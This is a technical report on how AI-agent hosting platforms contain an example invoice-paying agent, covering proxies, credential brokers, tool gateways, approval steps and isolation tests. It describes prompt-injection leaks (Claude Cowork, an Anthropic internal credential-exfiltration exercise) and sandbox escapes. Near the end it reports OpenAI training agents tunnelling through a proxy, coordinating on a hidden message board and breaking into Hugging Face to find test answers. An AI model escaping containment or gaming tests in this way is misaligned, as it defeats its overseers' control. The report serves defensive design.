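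A developer can keep approval outside the sandbox by using a function tool. OpenAI's *Architecture* explains that these functions run in the developer's application, which receives the agent's call and returns a result. Anthropic's custom tools work the same way. For the invoice agent, the application could provide the same narrow payment function that suits an isolate and hold each payment until a manager approves it. The sandbox then needs neither the payments key nor a route to the payments service, so Python that an attacker has influenced can't skip the approval. This seems the best arrangement on either platform.

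Google Cloud advises "appropriate oversight" for agents that change data or use outside systems. The developer has to decide which oversight is appropriate and where to enforce it.

### Logs and the power to stop

Anthropic stores each session's event history on its servers, outside the sandbox, so Python code running in the sandbox cannot erase it (Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*). Developers and administrators can read the history in a console or send traces to their own monitoring system (Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*). OpenAI's *Observability and usage* describes a live stream of events, a saved history and exportable traces. According to the same document, OpenAI does not indicate when it has cut a command's output short, so someone investigating a wrong payment could not tell whether the recorded output is complete.

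AWS records who called AgentCore separately from the commands they sent, and developers can match the two records by request number. But when the developer's own harness starts a Python program, the harness doesn't use AWS's command function, so it has to log the program itself. If the harness runs in the same microVM as the generated code, an attacker might interfere with that log.

The developer's application stops an agent on Anthropic's platform by sending an interrupt, one of the events in Anthropic's *Session event stream*. OpenAI lets the application cancel the current turn, which keeps the conversation, or delete the session, which removes it from the API. A developer who suspects duplicate payments should cancel the turn and export the record before deleting anything. If the application closes the event stream on OpenAI's platform, it can no longer watch the agent through that stream,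 but the agent keeps working.

The platforms differ in how quickly they withdraw a credential. Anthropic checks its vaults periodically during a session, so a deleted or replaced credential stops working without a restart, though perhaps not immediately. On OpenAI's platform, a running sandbox keeps its original credential even if the developer replaces the one in the vault, and deleting the stored copy does not stop the session. OpenAI leaves the developer to revoke the credential at the payments service.

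Because it keeps these records, the host also holds clients' invoices. Both companies keep session data until the customer deletes it, and for this service OpenAI offers storage only in the United States. Moving the sandbox to the developer's own machines does not change OpenAI's retention terms.

### Missing, fixed and switched off

Settings that are off by default are the easiest problem to solve, though perhaps also the easiest to overlook. As on Workers, nothing about an agent with open networking prompts the developer to look for Anthropic's limited mode or OpenAI's list of hosts. Nor does anything prompt the developer to look for approval for shell commands on Anthropic's platform or for AWS's network logs. A short checklist before release would catch all of these.

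Some controls operate whether or not the developer wants them. Anthropic blocks sites on a general safety list even when networking is unrestricted. Anthropic cautions that this list does not limit which other sites the agent can reach, so it cannot replace the developer's own list. OpenAI can delete a sandbox after an hour without activity or automatic keep-alive signals, and the developer cannot change that period. An application has to work around such rules, for instance by saving files before a sandbox expires.

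If a platform lacks a safety control, the developer must build it in the application or choose another platform. AgentCore has no check that ties a session to a user, and the Agents API documents no approval step for the tools that OpenAI runs. File permissions on AgentCore's persistent storage are the most misleading case, because they appear to work.

### The case for specialist maintenance

A small team that hosts its own agent has to build most of what these platforms provide. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, a guide for developers who run the company's harness on their own machines, recommends a gateway that checks who is calling and a proxy that limits where the agent can connect, adds credentials and logs requests. It lists five precautions for containers shared by several clients. One is to turn off a memory feature that loads notes into the model's instructions even when the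 developer has told the SDK not to load settings files. A team that missed this could let one client's details reach another client's agent. Sessions also have no overall time limit. If the SDK can't copy part of a transcript to permanent storage, it reports an error, drops that part and continues.

Anthropic argues that teams too often spend development time on security, permissions and the harness instead of their product. It has an interest in saying so, but the length of its hosting guide supports the point. Specialists can also build controls that few customers would attempt, such as a proxy outside the sandbox that replaces placeholders with keys. Anthropic explains that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whatever causes an attempt to extract them.

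There is little outside evidence on whether the result is safer. Pluto Security tried to bypass Anthropic's network limits and failed on every route. It found three independent layers of control, so defeating one would not defeat the others. This is encouraging, but it is one company's test of one platform, covers only network access, and applies only to customers who switch the limits on.

Pirch and colleagues' results for four open-source agents suggest that self-hosted harnesses often have weak internal boundaries, but their study did not include a managed platform for comparison. The customer results in OpenAI's announcement measure performance rather than containment. One company's evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85, and its delays fell to a quarter of their previous level. Incident rates for comparable managed and self-built agents would be much better evidence about containment.

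The defaults weaken the argument for leaving safety controls to a platform's specialists. Anthropic and OpenAI give agents created through their APIs open network access by default, and AWS's tool writes access policies that AWS tells customers not to use in production. These choices make a first trial easier, but a careful small team that starts with a closed network could well end up with tighter limits than a customer who accepts the platform's defaults.

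The host's maintenance also has limits. Google Cloud publishes new machine and container images when it finds vulnerabilities, but customers must make sure their services use them. AWS patches the kernel under every AgentCore agent, but it stops patching a version of a programming language's runtime once support for that version ends. A host's mistake affects all of its customers at once, as the leak through Claude Cowork's proxy could have, but a fix also reaches all of them.

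The argument is strongest for the sandbox, the kernel and the credential proxy, which are the same for every customer and need constant attention. It is weakest for rules about suppliers and amounts, which the developer has to write on any platform.

### The invoice agent on the five controls

The table applies to a developer who has replaced the permissive default settings with restrictive ones and, with Anthropic and OpenAI, has moved payments into a function that runs in the developer's own application.

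| Control | AWS AgentCore Runtime | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API | Google Managed Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | Weak on persistent storage: permissions have no effect | Partial: the developer chooses the files, but commands in the sandbox share access | Partial: same | Partial: same, and the agent can write to attached cloud storage |
| Network destinations | Partial: firewall rules cover harness and Python together | Good: a list of hosts, plus Anthropic's own additions | Good: a list of exact hosts for the sandbox | Good: closed until the developer lists domains |
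| Credentials | Weak for role keys, better for keys in AgentCore Identity | Strong: the payments key stays in the application | Strong: same | Weak: the agent can use any credential it receives |
| Approval of actions | Partial: the harness can ask, but the Python may bypass it | Strong: the application holds each payment | Strong: same | Weak: no documented setting |
| Logging and stopping | Good: AWS's own records and time limits, but the harness's log is exposed | Good: a record outside the sandbox, and an interrupt | Good: same, though output may be incomplete | Partial: platform logs, and several governance features still in preview |

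Google's closed network helps the invoice agent less than you would expect from its score. The agent can't pay a bill until the developer opens a route to the payments service and supplies a credential, and the Python code may then be able to use both. On any of these platforms, a payments account that can only prepare transfers for a manager to release would limit the damage.

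## Which lost controls can be rebuilt outside the runtime?

If the invoice agent's payments account can only prepare transfers, that limit works equally well on a Lambda function, in a browser or on a managed platform, because the payments service enforces it on its own machines. Everything else the agent does to the outside world also requires its code to send a request, and any component that forwards or receives the request can refuse it, no matter who controls the agent's kernel.

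*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) presents controls for agents that manage server clusters. The design assumes that an attacker already has complete control of the agent, and it sends every action through a check that the agent cannot avoid, which security engineers call complete mediation.

Components outside the runtime can do most of the work of limiting destinations, protecting credentials and approving actions, because all three concern requests that leave the environment. They can't restore file rules, because nothing leaves the machine when the Python code reads a payroll file. The only outside remedy is to keep the file off the machine. Logging and stopping can be partly rebuilt. A proxy can record what crosses the boundary, and withdrawing a key stops the agent from making payments, though its process keeps running.

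### A proxy that limits destinations

The Python code should be able to connect to outside hosts only through a proxy that checks each requested host against the developer's list. For cloud hosts, Anthropic suggests a private network with no internet gateway and firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. Lambda, Cloud Run and AgentCore can all attach an agent to a private network, so a developer can build this without control over the kernel.

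The agent can bypass the proxy if any other route stays open. Name lookups are easy to forget because programs make them before they connect. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites an OpenAI report from September about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter did not cover. Ghosh's open-source sandbox runs each job in a microVM with no network card. The only way out is a channel to the host machine, where a proxy looks up names itself, refuses private addresses and connects to the exact address it has checked. A developer on Lambda cannot remove the network card, and should test separately whether the private network's name server answers any query the agent sends.

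A proxy that does not decrypt traffic also relies on the host name that the program supplies, so code can sometimes give an approved name while reaching a different site.

### Everything reachable at an approved domain

Even a proxy with no gaps may permit more than its list of approved domains suggests. In the Claude Cowork leak, the agent followed instructions hidden in a file and uploaded the user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own API, which was an approved destination. Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on destinations and now describes it as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves every function it offers.

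A payments service's domain probably offers functions for paying bills, adding payees, exporting statements and changing contact details, but the agent needs only one of these. Ghosh acknowledges that Tracekit Box has a similar limit, since it controls which hosts the agent contacts but not what it sends. An approved host that fetches pages on request can also pass data to unapproved hosts.

Anthropic put its fix inside Cowork's virtual machine because its API servers could not tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. A service can only apply rules based on what it can recognise in a request. For the payments service to treat the agent more strictly than it treats a clerk, the agent needs its own account or key.

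### A credential broker

A broker outside the agent's environment adds the payments key to approved requests, as on the managed platforms. This protects the key from theft, but the broker must also read the request to limit what the agent does with the key.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a broker that handles Git requests from inside a sandbox. Git logs in to the broker with a credential that works only there. The broker checks what each request would change, for example whether it affects only the branch assigned to the session, before adding the real token and contacting GitHub. A payments broker could work the same way, rejecting everything except requests to prepare a transfer.

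Code can bypass a broker if it finds another usable credential in its environment. On AgentCore, the Python code can obtain the keys for the agent's role. If that role can read the company's secrets store, the code can get the payments key there without going through the broker.

A broker may also cover only some of the places where an agent runs. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, can run code in Docker or on several outside services. The company's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* states that the broker works only with Docker so far. A developer who moves the agent to Modal or Daytona, which host agent sandboxes, loses this protection and must find another way to supply keys. According to the same document, the protection also fails if an attacker steals the broker's certificate key or redirects traffic to another proxy.

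### A gateway that checks each tool call

A tool gateway checks the action as well as the destination. When the model requests a tool, the harness sends the call to the gateway, which checks the caller, the tool and the arguments before forwarding it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced such checks for AgentCore's gateway on 3 March. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that once the developer attaches a policy engine, the gateway refuses every call that no policy permits. The gateway also leaves tools that the policies would always refuse out of the list it gives the model.

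Developers write these policies in Cedar, a small language that AWS designed for access rules. A policy for the invoice agent might permit payments only when the caller works in finance and the amount is below €1,000. The gateway takes the caller's department from a signed token, which the model can't change, but it takes the amount from the model's tool call. It can enforce the limit, but it can't check whether the model copied the amount correctly from the bill.

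Because Cedar has no loops or memory, AWS can analyse a set of policies mathematically before they take effect. In one of its examples, someone adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. The exception then covers fewer orders, so the rule permits discounts that it used to refuse. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. The analysis can't show whether the company chose the right limit.

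Because Cedar has no memory, it also cannot add up payments, so ten payments of €900 would each pass the €1,000 limit. Enforcing a daily total requires a component that keeps records. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* mention such a component with a narrower purpose, a payments feature for agents that buy from online merchants. It checks a session's budget before signing a payment.

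AWS limits its guarantee to calls that pass through the gateway, so the developer has to stop the Python code from paying directly. The developer can do this with network rules or by giving only the gateway a working key.

A gateway in front of the agent works only if callers cannot reach the runtime directly. According to AWS, the way to block direct calls depends on how callers identify themselves. If they use AWS credentials, the developer can make the runtime accept only the gateway's role. If they use tokens from an identity provider, the developer can use a runtime setting to restrict calls to approved workloads.

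Since September, AWS's managed harness has also been able to use a developer's function to allow or deny each tool call. The function runs elsewhere, but the harness shares a microVM with the generated code, so this check is probably easier to evade than the gateway's.

### Rules at the receiving service

A rule at the payments service is the hardest to avoid, because a request has to reach that service to have any effect there. Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines and accepts changes through a central server. A policy on that server, which applies only to requests from agents, lets them change how many copies of a program are running but not reduce the number to zero or delete the program. The policy applies even if an agent bypasses the tool gateway and contacts the server with a stolen token.

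The policy identifies agents by their account names, so an agent with an administrator's token could bypass it. The invoice agent could do the same with a finance director's login. Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the whole design resists attack, but the case for this part is still strong because the server that makes the change also checks it.

Narasimha also recommends tokens that name both the agent and the person it works for, so that the service permits only what both are allowed to do. A clerk who cannot approve payments could not then do so through the agent. In October, AWS added a related control to AgentCore that can limit each session to its own data, even when sessions share a role. This would help a software firm that runs the agent for many clients.

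Developers rarely own the services their agents call. If a payments provider doesn't let developers restrict payees, the developer has to check each payee before the request reaches the provider, or choose another provider.

### The limits of asking a person

When a developer can't restrict the environment, the easiest substitute is to ask a person before each action. Claude Code began this way, and its users approved about 93% of the prompts. Experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted the agent more often. After Anthropic added an operating system sandbox, prompts fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions the sandbox contained. When there are fewer prompts, people are more likely to read them.

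Approval also fails when the person giving instructions has been deceived. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt looked like an ordinary task but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The company's model-level defences check actions against what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

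All 25 trials used the same prompt, so the result is not a general failure rate. But it does mean that a company should not let the employee who gives the invoice agent a task also approve the resulting payment. The approver should see the supplier and amount from the company's records, not from the agent's summary.

### Running AgentCore on machines in the customer's account

Developers who need file rules or security monitoring inside the environment have to move the code to machines that they or the deployer control. In August, AWS introduced a partial version of this with the Instances option for AgentCore Runtime, which runs agents on virtual machines in the customer's AWS account for up to 14 days a session. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes it as a product for teams whose agents need sessions longer than the eight-hour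 microVM limit, so security was probably not the main reason for it.

The option restores several controls. Customers can inspect the machines, apply their company-wide restrictions and record network traffic. Since November, they have also been able to run an agent as root or let it start its own virtual machines. The harness could then run the Python code in a microVM that has neither the payments key nor a network connection, which would create the boundary that a standard AgentCore session lacks.

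According to AWS's *Instances*, AWS still launches, patches and removes the machines, and customers have fewer permissions over them than over ordinary rented ones. A restarted session may receive a newer system image, so a session that runs without a break could wait up to two weeks for a patch.

Customers also have to keep their own agents apart. Several agents can share one machine and its files, and AWS states that the containers they run in are not a security boundary. Any code on the machine can read the role keys of every agent there. AWS puts two agents on the same machine when their requests use the same machine template and session identifier. A firm that used client numbers as session identifiers for both its invoice agent and its payroll agent could accidentally put both on the same machine.

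An agent that runs as root gets a machine to itself, but it can read every file on that machine and stop the AWS components that collect logs. AWS can still end the session from outside. Developers remain responsible for matching sessions to users, as they are with microVMs. For the most sensitive deployments, AWS recommends calling the agent through a separate AWS identity for each user or client, so that AWS's access system keeps them separate.

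### Splitting the harness from the machine that runs its tools

Claude Managed Agents offers a hybrid arrangement in which Anthropic runs the harness and the customer runs the tools. Anthropic places each session in a queue. A worker program on the customer's machine claims the session, executes the tool calls Claude requests and returns the results. The worker needs only outgoing connections, so the customer does not have to open its network to Anthropic. If no worker is available, the session waits. VentureBeat contrasted this split with OpenAI's Agents SDK, which had gained local execution in April without separating the harness from the tools.

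The customer regains control of the kernel, files, network and monitoring around the tools. Anthropic tells customers to keep their main API key off the worker's machine, because the agent's tool calls could read it. The customer is also responsible for isolating tools from each other. Anthropic may not notice if someone steals the worker's key, but once the customer revokes the key, it stops working at the next request.

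Some of the protections on Anthropic's own machines don't carry over. Anthropic says customers who want to use placeholders instead of real keys have to run their own proxy to swap in the keys. Memory stores, which hold an agent's notes between sessions, are also less protected. When a customer marks one as read-only, Anthropic protects the original, but shell commands can still alter the copy on the worker's machine. If the invoice agent's list of approved suppliers were in that store, the agent could add an unapproved supplier and use the altered list for the rest of the session. Anthropic advises turning off the shell tool where this matters and giving the agent no other tool that can write to the files.

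A "self-hosted" sandbox can run on a third-party provider's hardware instead of the customer's own. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as providers. Vercel's firewall adds credentials outside the sandbox. Cloudflare offers a proxy that can add credentials, restrict domains or run the developer's code on each request. A customer who chooses one of these providers gets better controls outside the sandbox, but may not gain any power over the kernel.

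Anthropic also lets customers run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines. Its *Self-hosted environments* says that most teams are better served by Anthropic's hosting, partly because self-hosting customers must maintain the machine image and the network. Code and secrets stay on the customer's machines, but prompts, replies and tool results still go to Anthropic. Customers can send the model requests to Amazon or Google instead, but the conversation still goes to Anthropic, and the central policies that their administrators set on claude.ai no longer reach those sessions.

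### A payment path for the invoice agent

The developer can move the narrow payment function suggested for isolates to their own server. The agent never holds the payments key and can only ask the function to pay an invoice by number. This design works on most of the server platforms discussed so far because it needs no special rights over the agent's kernel.

| Step | What the check refuses | How the check could fail |
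|---|---|---|
| The Python code extracts amounts, with a proxy as its only way out | Connections to unlisted hosts | Data leaves through a listed host |
| The agent sends an invoice number through the tool gateway | Other tools, and requests for another client | The agent has a direct route to the payment function |
| The payment function takes the supplier, amount and account from company records | Duplicates, bills without a purchase order, and payments above the daily total | The code has a mistake, or the records are wrong |
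| A manager reviews large payments and recently changed accounts | Payments the manager doesn't recognise | The manager approves without reading |
| A broker adds the payments key | Requests from anything except the payment function | Another copy of the key exists |
| The payments service applies its own limits | Unregistered payees and amounts above its cap | Someone uses a login with wider rights |

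If the forged invoice arrives again, the Python code may read the stranger's account number and the model may treat it as genuine, but neither can put that number into a payment. The function rejects any invoice that matches no purchase order. If the forger copied a real order, the money goes to the real supplier.

Managers see only large payments and changed accounts, which keeps their queue short. On AWS, a workflow whose steps the developer has set in advance could handle this step. An agent can start the workflow through a connector that AWS added in October, and the workflow can wait for a person's answer. The agent can't skip the wait unless it has another way to pay.

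The design adds several components to maintain, and a failure in any of them stops payments. A company that pays a dozen small bills a month might do better to have the agent draft each payment at the bank and a person send it.

### Harms that remain

If a supplier overcharges the company or bills it for goods that never arrived, every check still passes as long as the amount matches the purchase order. The payment also goes to the wrong place if a fraudster has persuaded an employee to change a supplier's account in the company's records and the manager doesn't notice. These frauds existed before AI agents, and controls on the agent do little against them.

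The contents of bills can still leak. The harness has to contact its model provider, so if it shares an environment with the Python code, the proxy's list must include that provider. Code influenced by an attacker could then try to send data to the attacker's own account with the provider, as in the Cowork case. To prevent this, the proxy would have to check which account each request uses, and few ready-made domain lists support that. An agent that can reply to suppliers by email could also send confidential amounts to the wrong person.

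An attacker who can't steal money could still use hidden instructions to make the agent ignore genuine bills, or fill the manager's queue with doubtful ones until a bad payment gets through. A limit on requests per hour would help keep the queue from filling up. Someone has to compare unpaid bills with the mailbox to find the ones the agent ignored.

The new components can also have flaws. Anthropic reports that the virtual machine software, gVisor and seccomp proved dependable across its products, while its own custom proxy failed. Ghosh's automated tests of Tracekit Box found nine faults, all since fixed, in code that included its address checks and its handling of secrets. A developer who replaces missing kernel controls with a new gateway and payment function is relying on code that few people have examined instead of well-tested code. Using established proxy software such as Envoy reduces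 this risk. The developer has to write the payment function, so it should be short enough for a second person to review in full.

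## How can a developer check isolation they cannot inspect?

The developer of the invoice agent can read their own payment function, but not the configuration of the host's kernel or firewall. They have to judge that configuration from what they can observe by running code inside the environment, from the logs in their own account, and from the host's documents.

Code inside the environment can report which user it runs as, which files it can open and which servers it can reach. It can also report a kernel version, but in a Firecracker microVM this is the guest kernel's version, and gVisor reports a version of its own. Neither shows whether the host's kernel has been patched. The developer's own settings can also mislead. On AgentCore's persistent storage, for example, file permissions look correct but have no effect. A developer therefore learns more by trying a forbidden action than by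 reading the setting that forbids it.

Account logs usually list sessions and calls to the host's services, but they contain only what the host's programmers chose to record. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents in isolation, adds developers' keys to approved requests. From version 0.43.0, it failed to recheck the destination on later runs, so a key could go to a server the developer had never approved. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the security logs did not show that Docker had added the key, and the activity looked legitimate. Docker fixed the flaw, which affected keys for 13 services, in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, but users had to install the update and review their old approvals themselves.

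A complete log may not help much either. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Similarly, a payment to a stranger would appear in the log as an ordinary payment.

A host's documents describe how a boundary should work and sometimes its limits. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the manual for the network filter on its agent sandboxes, is unusually specific about limits. It warns that a policy which allows address ranges but no domains leaves name lookups open. It also says that a policy read back from Vercel is incomplete, so a developer who wants a full record of the rules they set needs to keep a copy. But a manual can't describe a flaw that the host hasn't found, and a test run from inside the sandbox covers only the routes that someone thinks to try. Neither can confirm which of the host's staff can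 open a session.

### Harmless checks for the invoice agent

The developer can run these checks in the real environment with a fake invoice, a dummy payments key and their own test server.

| What to try from the agent's Python | Result if the control works | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the test server, which is not on the approved list, by name and by numeric address | Both attempts fail, and the test server records no visit | An approved server may pass data on |
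| Look up a name in a domain whose name server the developer runs | The name server receives no query | A wildcard in the approved list may permit other lookups |
| Change a line in the read-only supplier list, then read the file again | The write fails and the list is the same | The agent may be using another copy of the list |
| Open a dummy payroll file outside the permitted folders | The file does not open | Other programs in the environment may have wider access |
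| Search files and environment variables for the dummy key | Only a placeholder turns up, or nothing | A metadata service may still supply other keys |
| Request a payment with no purchase order, using the payments service's test mode | The payment function refuses, and the service receives nothing | The code may have a direct route to the service |
| End the session while it sends the time to an approved address every second | The messages stop promptly | Keys that the session used may remain valid |

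Whenever a test shows that Python code can't reach a blocked server, the developer should check that it can reach an approved one. If it can't reach either, the network may be down, and the failed connection doesn't show that the filter works. The developer should also look for every attempt in the logs, because a control that blocks without logging gives no warning of an attack.

Developers need to test DNS lookups separately because hosts have overlooked them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company BeyondTrust had found that the sandbox mode of AgentCore Code Interpreter, an AWS service meant to isolate agents' code from outside systems, allowed outgoing lookups. Any customer could have discovered this with a single lookup, though only AWS could block the lookups within its service.

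A passing result can become outdated when the developer changes a rule or the host changes its software. Vercel applies a new network policy to the running sandbox, then saves it for later sessions. If the save fails, the current session uses the new policy but the next one starts with the old one. Vercel sandboxes have open internet access by default, so a developer should set restrictions when creating the sandbox and repeat the network checks after each change.

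The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), bases the amount of testing on how independently an agent works. Where a person approves the agent's actions, the framework requires evidence that the approval step works, records of attempts to cross a boundary, and a quarterly test of the human override. For agents that work largely alone, it requires a test of the stop function every month or after each deployment. An invoice agent that pays small bills itself and asks a manager about large ones falls between these levels. The stricter schedule seems right for it because nobody approves the small payments.

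None of these checks involves trying to break through the host's own boundary. An attempt could disrupt other customers, so researchers should try this only on their own machines or in a programme the host has opened for that purpose.

### When isolation keeps the customer's security software out

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor programs, files and connections for signs of an attack. This software could not inspect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. It could detect only a single process, so it could not distinguish an agent adding up invoices from one copying payroll files.

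Anthropic's partial remedy is to export event logs. An investigator could use them to trace a wrong payment, but they arrive too late to stop one. They also come from Anthropic's own product, so they are not an independent check on it. Anthropic has also moved the agent loop and local tool servers out of the virtual machine. It moved the loop because Cowork had been unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, and the tool servers partly because they were harder to audit inside. A customer's software can probably monitor those parts now, but it still can't inspect the code that Claude runs, which stays inside the virtual machine.

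Developers can sometimes get a live record of network requests instead. Vercel lets developers forward a sandbox's requests to their own proxy, with a signed token that identifies the sandbox. Unlike an exported log, the proxy can refuse a request. But if the developer adds conditions to a domain's forwarding rule, requests that don't meet them go straight to the destination and never appear in the proxy's log. The proxy also records nothing about the files the agent's code opens.

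### Certificates, tests and attestation

CoSAI gives examples of the minimum evidence that customers should get from each kind of vendor. A cloud or platform provider should supply a SOC 2 Type II report, a penetration test summary and a commitment on incident response. A company that provides agents should also document how they behave and how a person can override them. A provider could meet all of these reasonable requests even if a customer's network rule had no effect.

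A SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a period, usually several months. It is decent evidence that the host reviews staff access and installs patches as it says it does. Auditors mostly examine procedures and records, so the report is weak evidence about whether an agent's code can get past the network filter. Developers should also check that the report covers the agent product, which may be newer than the audit.

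Penetration testers try to break the system, but providers often share only a summary of the findings. In a full report on an AI service from ExpressVPN, the security testing firm Cure53 (2026) rated missing signature checks in the service's hardware attestation as high severity. It rated the lack of limits on outgoing traffic at the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, as low. The low-rated finding might matter more for an agent that reads strangers' mail, but a summary of serious findings would leave it out. A customer should ask for the scope of the test and the full list of findings, including which ones the provider has fixed.

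Incident notices may come well after customers needed to know about a problem. Attackers broke into Vercel's systems through another company's compromised application, and Vercel disclosed the breach in April 2026. The security company Trend Micro cites a customer who reported receiving an alert about a leaked credential nine days before the disclosure. This is one customer's account, but it is a good reason not to assume that a host is secure because it hasn't reported a problem. Without waiting for the host, the invoice agent's developer can set up an alert at the payments service for any use of the key from an unexpected address.

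Open-source code lets outsiders examine the isolation boundary, and Anthropic published Claude Code's sandbox runtime so that they could. But outsiders can't tell from published code which version a host runs or how the host has configured it. The code may also contain serious flaws that nobody has noticed. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes one in the Linux kernel's networking code. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning model. He demonstrated the host memory leak on Vercel's live sandboxes, but took full control of a host only in a laboratory copy.

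Vercel's sandboxes run in Firecracker microVMs, and pwn.ai found no misconfiguration in them. The flaw was in the host's kernel, so a customer who had studied all of Firecracker's code would have missed it. Vercel confirmed the leak and said no report showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. A Red Hat engineer wrote the Linux fix, which every affected host then had to install. Customers couldn't install it themselves, but because it is public, they can ask their provider when it installed the fix.

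Hardware attestation requires less trust in the host. The processor signs a statement about the software that a protected virtual machine started with, and the customer compares that statement with the expected values. For the invoice agent, this could prove that the machine started from the developer's approved image. Someone has to verify the signature, the step that Cure53 found missing. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cautions that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest or that the software it covers remains uncompromised.

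### The flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter

When Vercel introduced domain rules for its sandboxes, it told customers to list the domains they wanted and said that everything else was "denied by default". Writing for Vercel in August, Tuttle (2026) explained in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the filter runs on the host, where code in the sandbox cannot modify or bypass it. Tuttle added that a sandbox must account for every path by which untrusted code can communicate.

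Vercel (2026) then invited researchers to disprove its isolation claims, offering up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total from 18 August to 1 September. Ways around the network filter qualified. The contest turned up Yibelo's kernel flaw, so it is better evidence of serious testing than a certificate would be.

On 12 October, six weeks after the contest closed, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that data could leave through an approved server that then contacted an unapproved one, because the filter checked only the sandbox's own connection. The flaw appeared to be longstanding, so either nobody had reported it during the contest or Vercel had not yet been able to fix it.

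Customers could not repair the filter themselves because Vercel operates it on the host. Niv Hoffman, AIR's technology chief, said that Vercel had asked for time because it was unclear how to fix it. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. By early December, it appears not to have published a statement about the flaw or a date for a fix, so it is unknown how long the repair took or will take. Vercel's position is therefore known only through AIR, which sells security products and benefits from the attention.

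Vercel's firewall manual, last updated on 16 September, warns that code can give an approved host name and reach another site on the same infrastructure, as it can with other proxies that don't decrypt traffic. The manual does not mention AIR's flaw. An earlier version recommended domain rules for fine-grained control over services that share infrastructure. The newer wording is more accurate, but it helps only customers who reread the manual.

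A customer probably would not have noticed the flaw. Every connection from the sandbox went to an approved server, and Hoffman said that from inside the sandbox "everything looked fine". The check with an unlisted test server would also have passed, because the filter did refuse direct connections to unlisted servers. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

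Customers could still have limited the damage in advance. The invoice agent's Python only needs to extract amounts from a bill, so the developer could run it under Vercel's `deny-all` policy, which blocks all outgoing connections and name lookups. With no approved server to reach, the code could not have used this route. The harness would make any necessary connections from somewhere else.

### Is sandboxing enough for highly capable agents?

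Schneier (2026) reported in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that tests that year showed an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to hold an agent skilled in cyberattacks. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, has raised a problem that better virtual machines would not solve.

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) opens with agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems, whose only permitted way out was a proxy that fetched software packages. By late May, the agents had found a way through the proxy to the internet and turned it into a message board where they divided up work. They later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent posting to the board in late May but did nothing, and OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic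 crashed the proxy. OpenAI owned these systems and could inspect them as few cloud customers can, but this did not help until someone responded to what the team had found.

Green's argument builds on the message board, where some agents in separate sandboxes left messages in the package cache that altered how others behaved. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green asks readers to imagine email, Slack or shared documents instead of the cache, and personal agents deployed by different people instead of the training runs. This setup would have what a computer worm needs, a message that takes over an agent and an agent that carries it to the next one. The worm could spread even if every sandbox worked as designed, because each agent has permission to read and send messages.

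Green notes that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions of this kind, but that nobody had yet seen such an attack in the wild. An invoice agent could plausibly receive a bill with hidden instructions from one supplier's agent and pass them on in its reply to another supplier.

Abdollahi and colleagues cite OpenAI's incidents too, but propose a stronger sandbox. In Airlock, the agent runs in one hardware-protected virtual machine and the software that enforces its rules runs in another. Every file and network request from the agent must pass through the second machine, which also holds the keys. The rules should therefore hold even if the agent takes over its own kernel or the host is hostile. Airlock also anchors its audit records outside both machines, so a customer can detect later changes to them. In a prototype on a development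 board, file performance and short-message delay worsened by less than 15% and network capacity fell by half or more, which would matter little for an agent that handles invoices.

Airlock would give customers much better evidence about what a host is running and what an agent did. But it does not answer Green's argument, because its guarantees do not cover misuse of authorised remote services. For example, an email with hidden instructions, sent through an approved mail server, would pass every check.

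Before Green's essay appeared, CoSAI had distinguished between reaching a resource and having authority over it. In its example, an agent allowed to call a gym's booking service could also act on other people's reservations. CoSAI proposes tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition, and reducing the authority each time one agent delegates to another. These limits would not stop a message from spreading, but an agent taken over by a worm could do much less.

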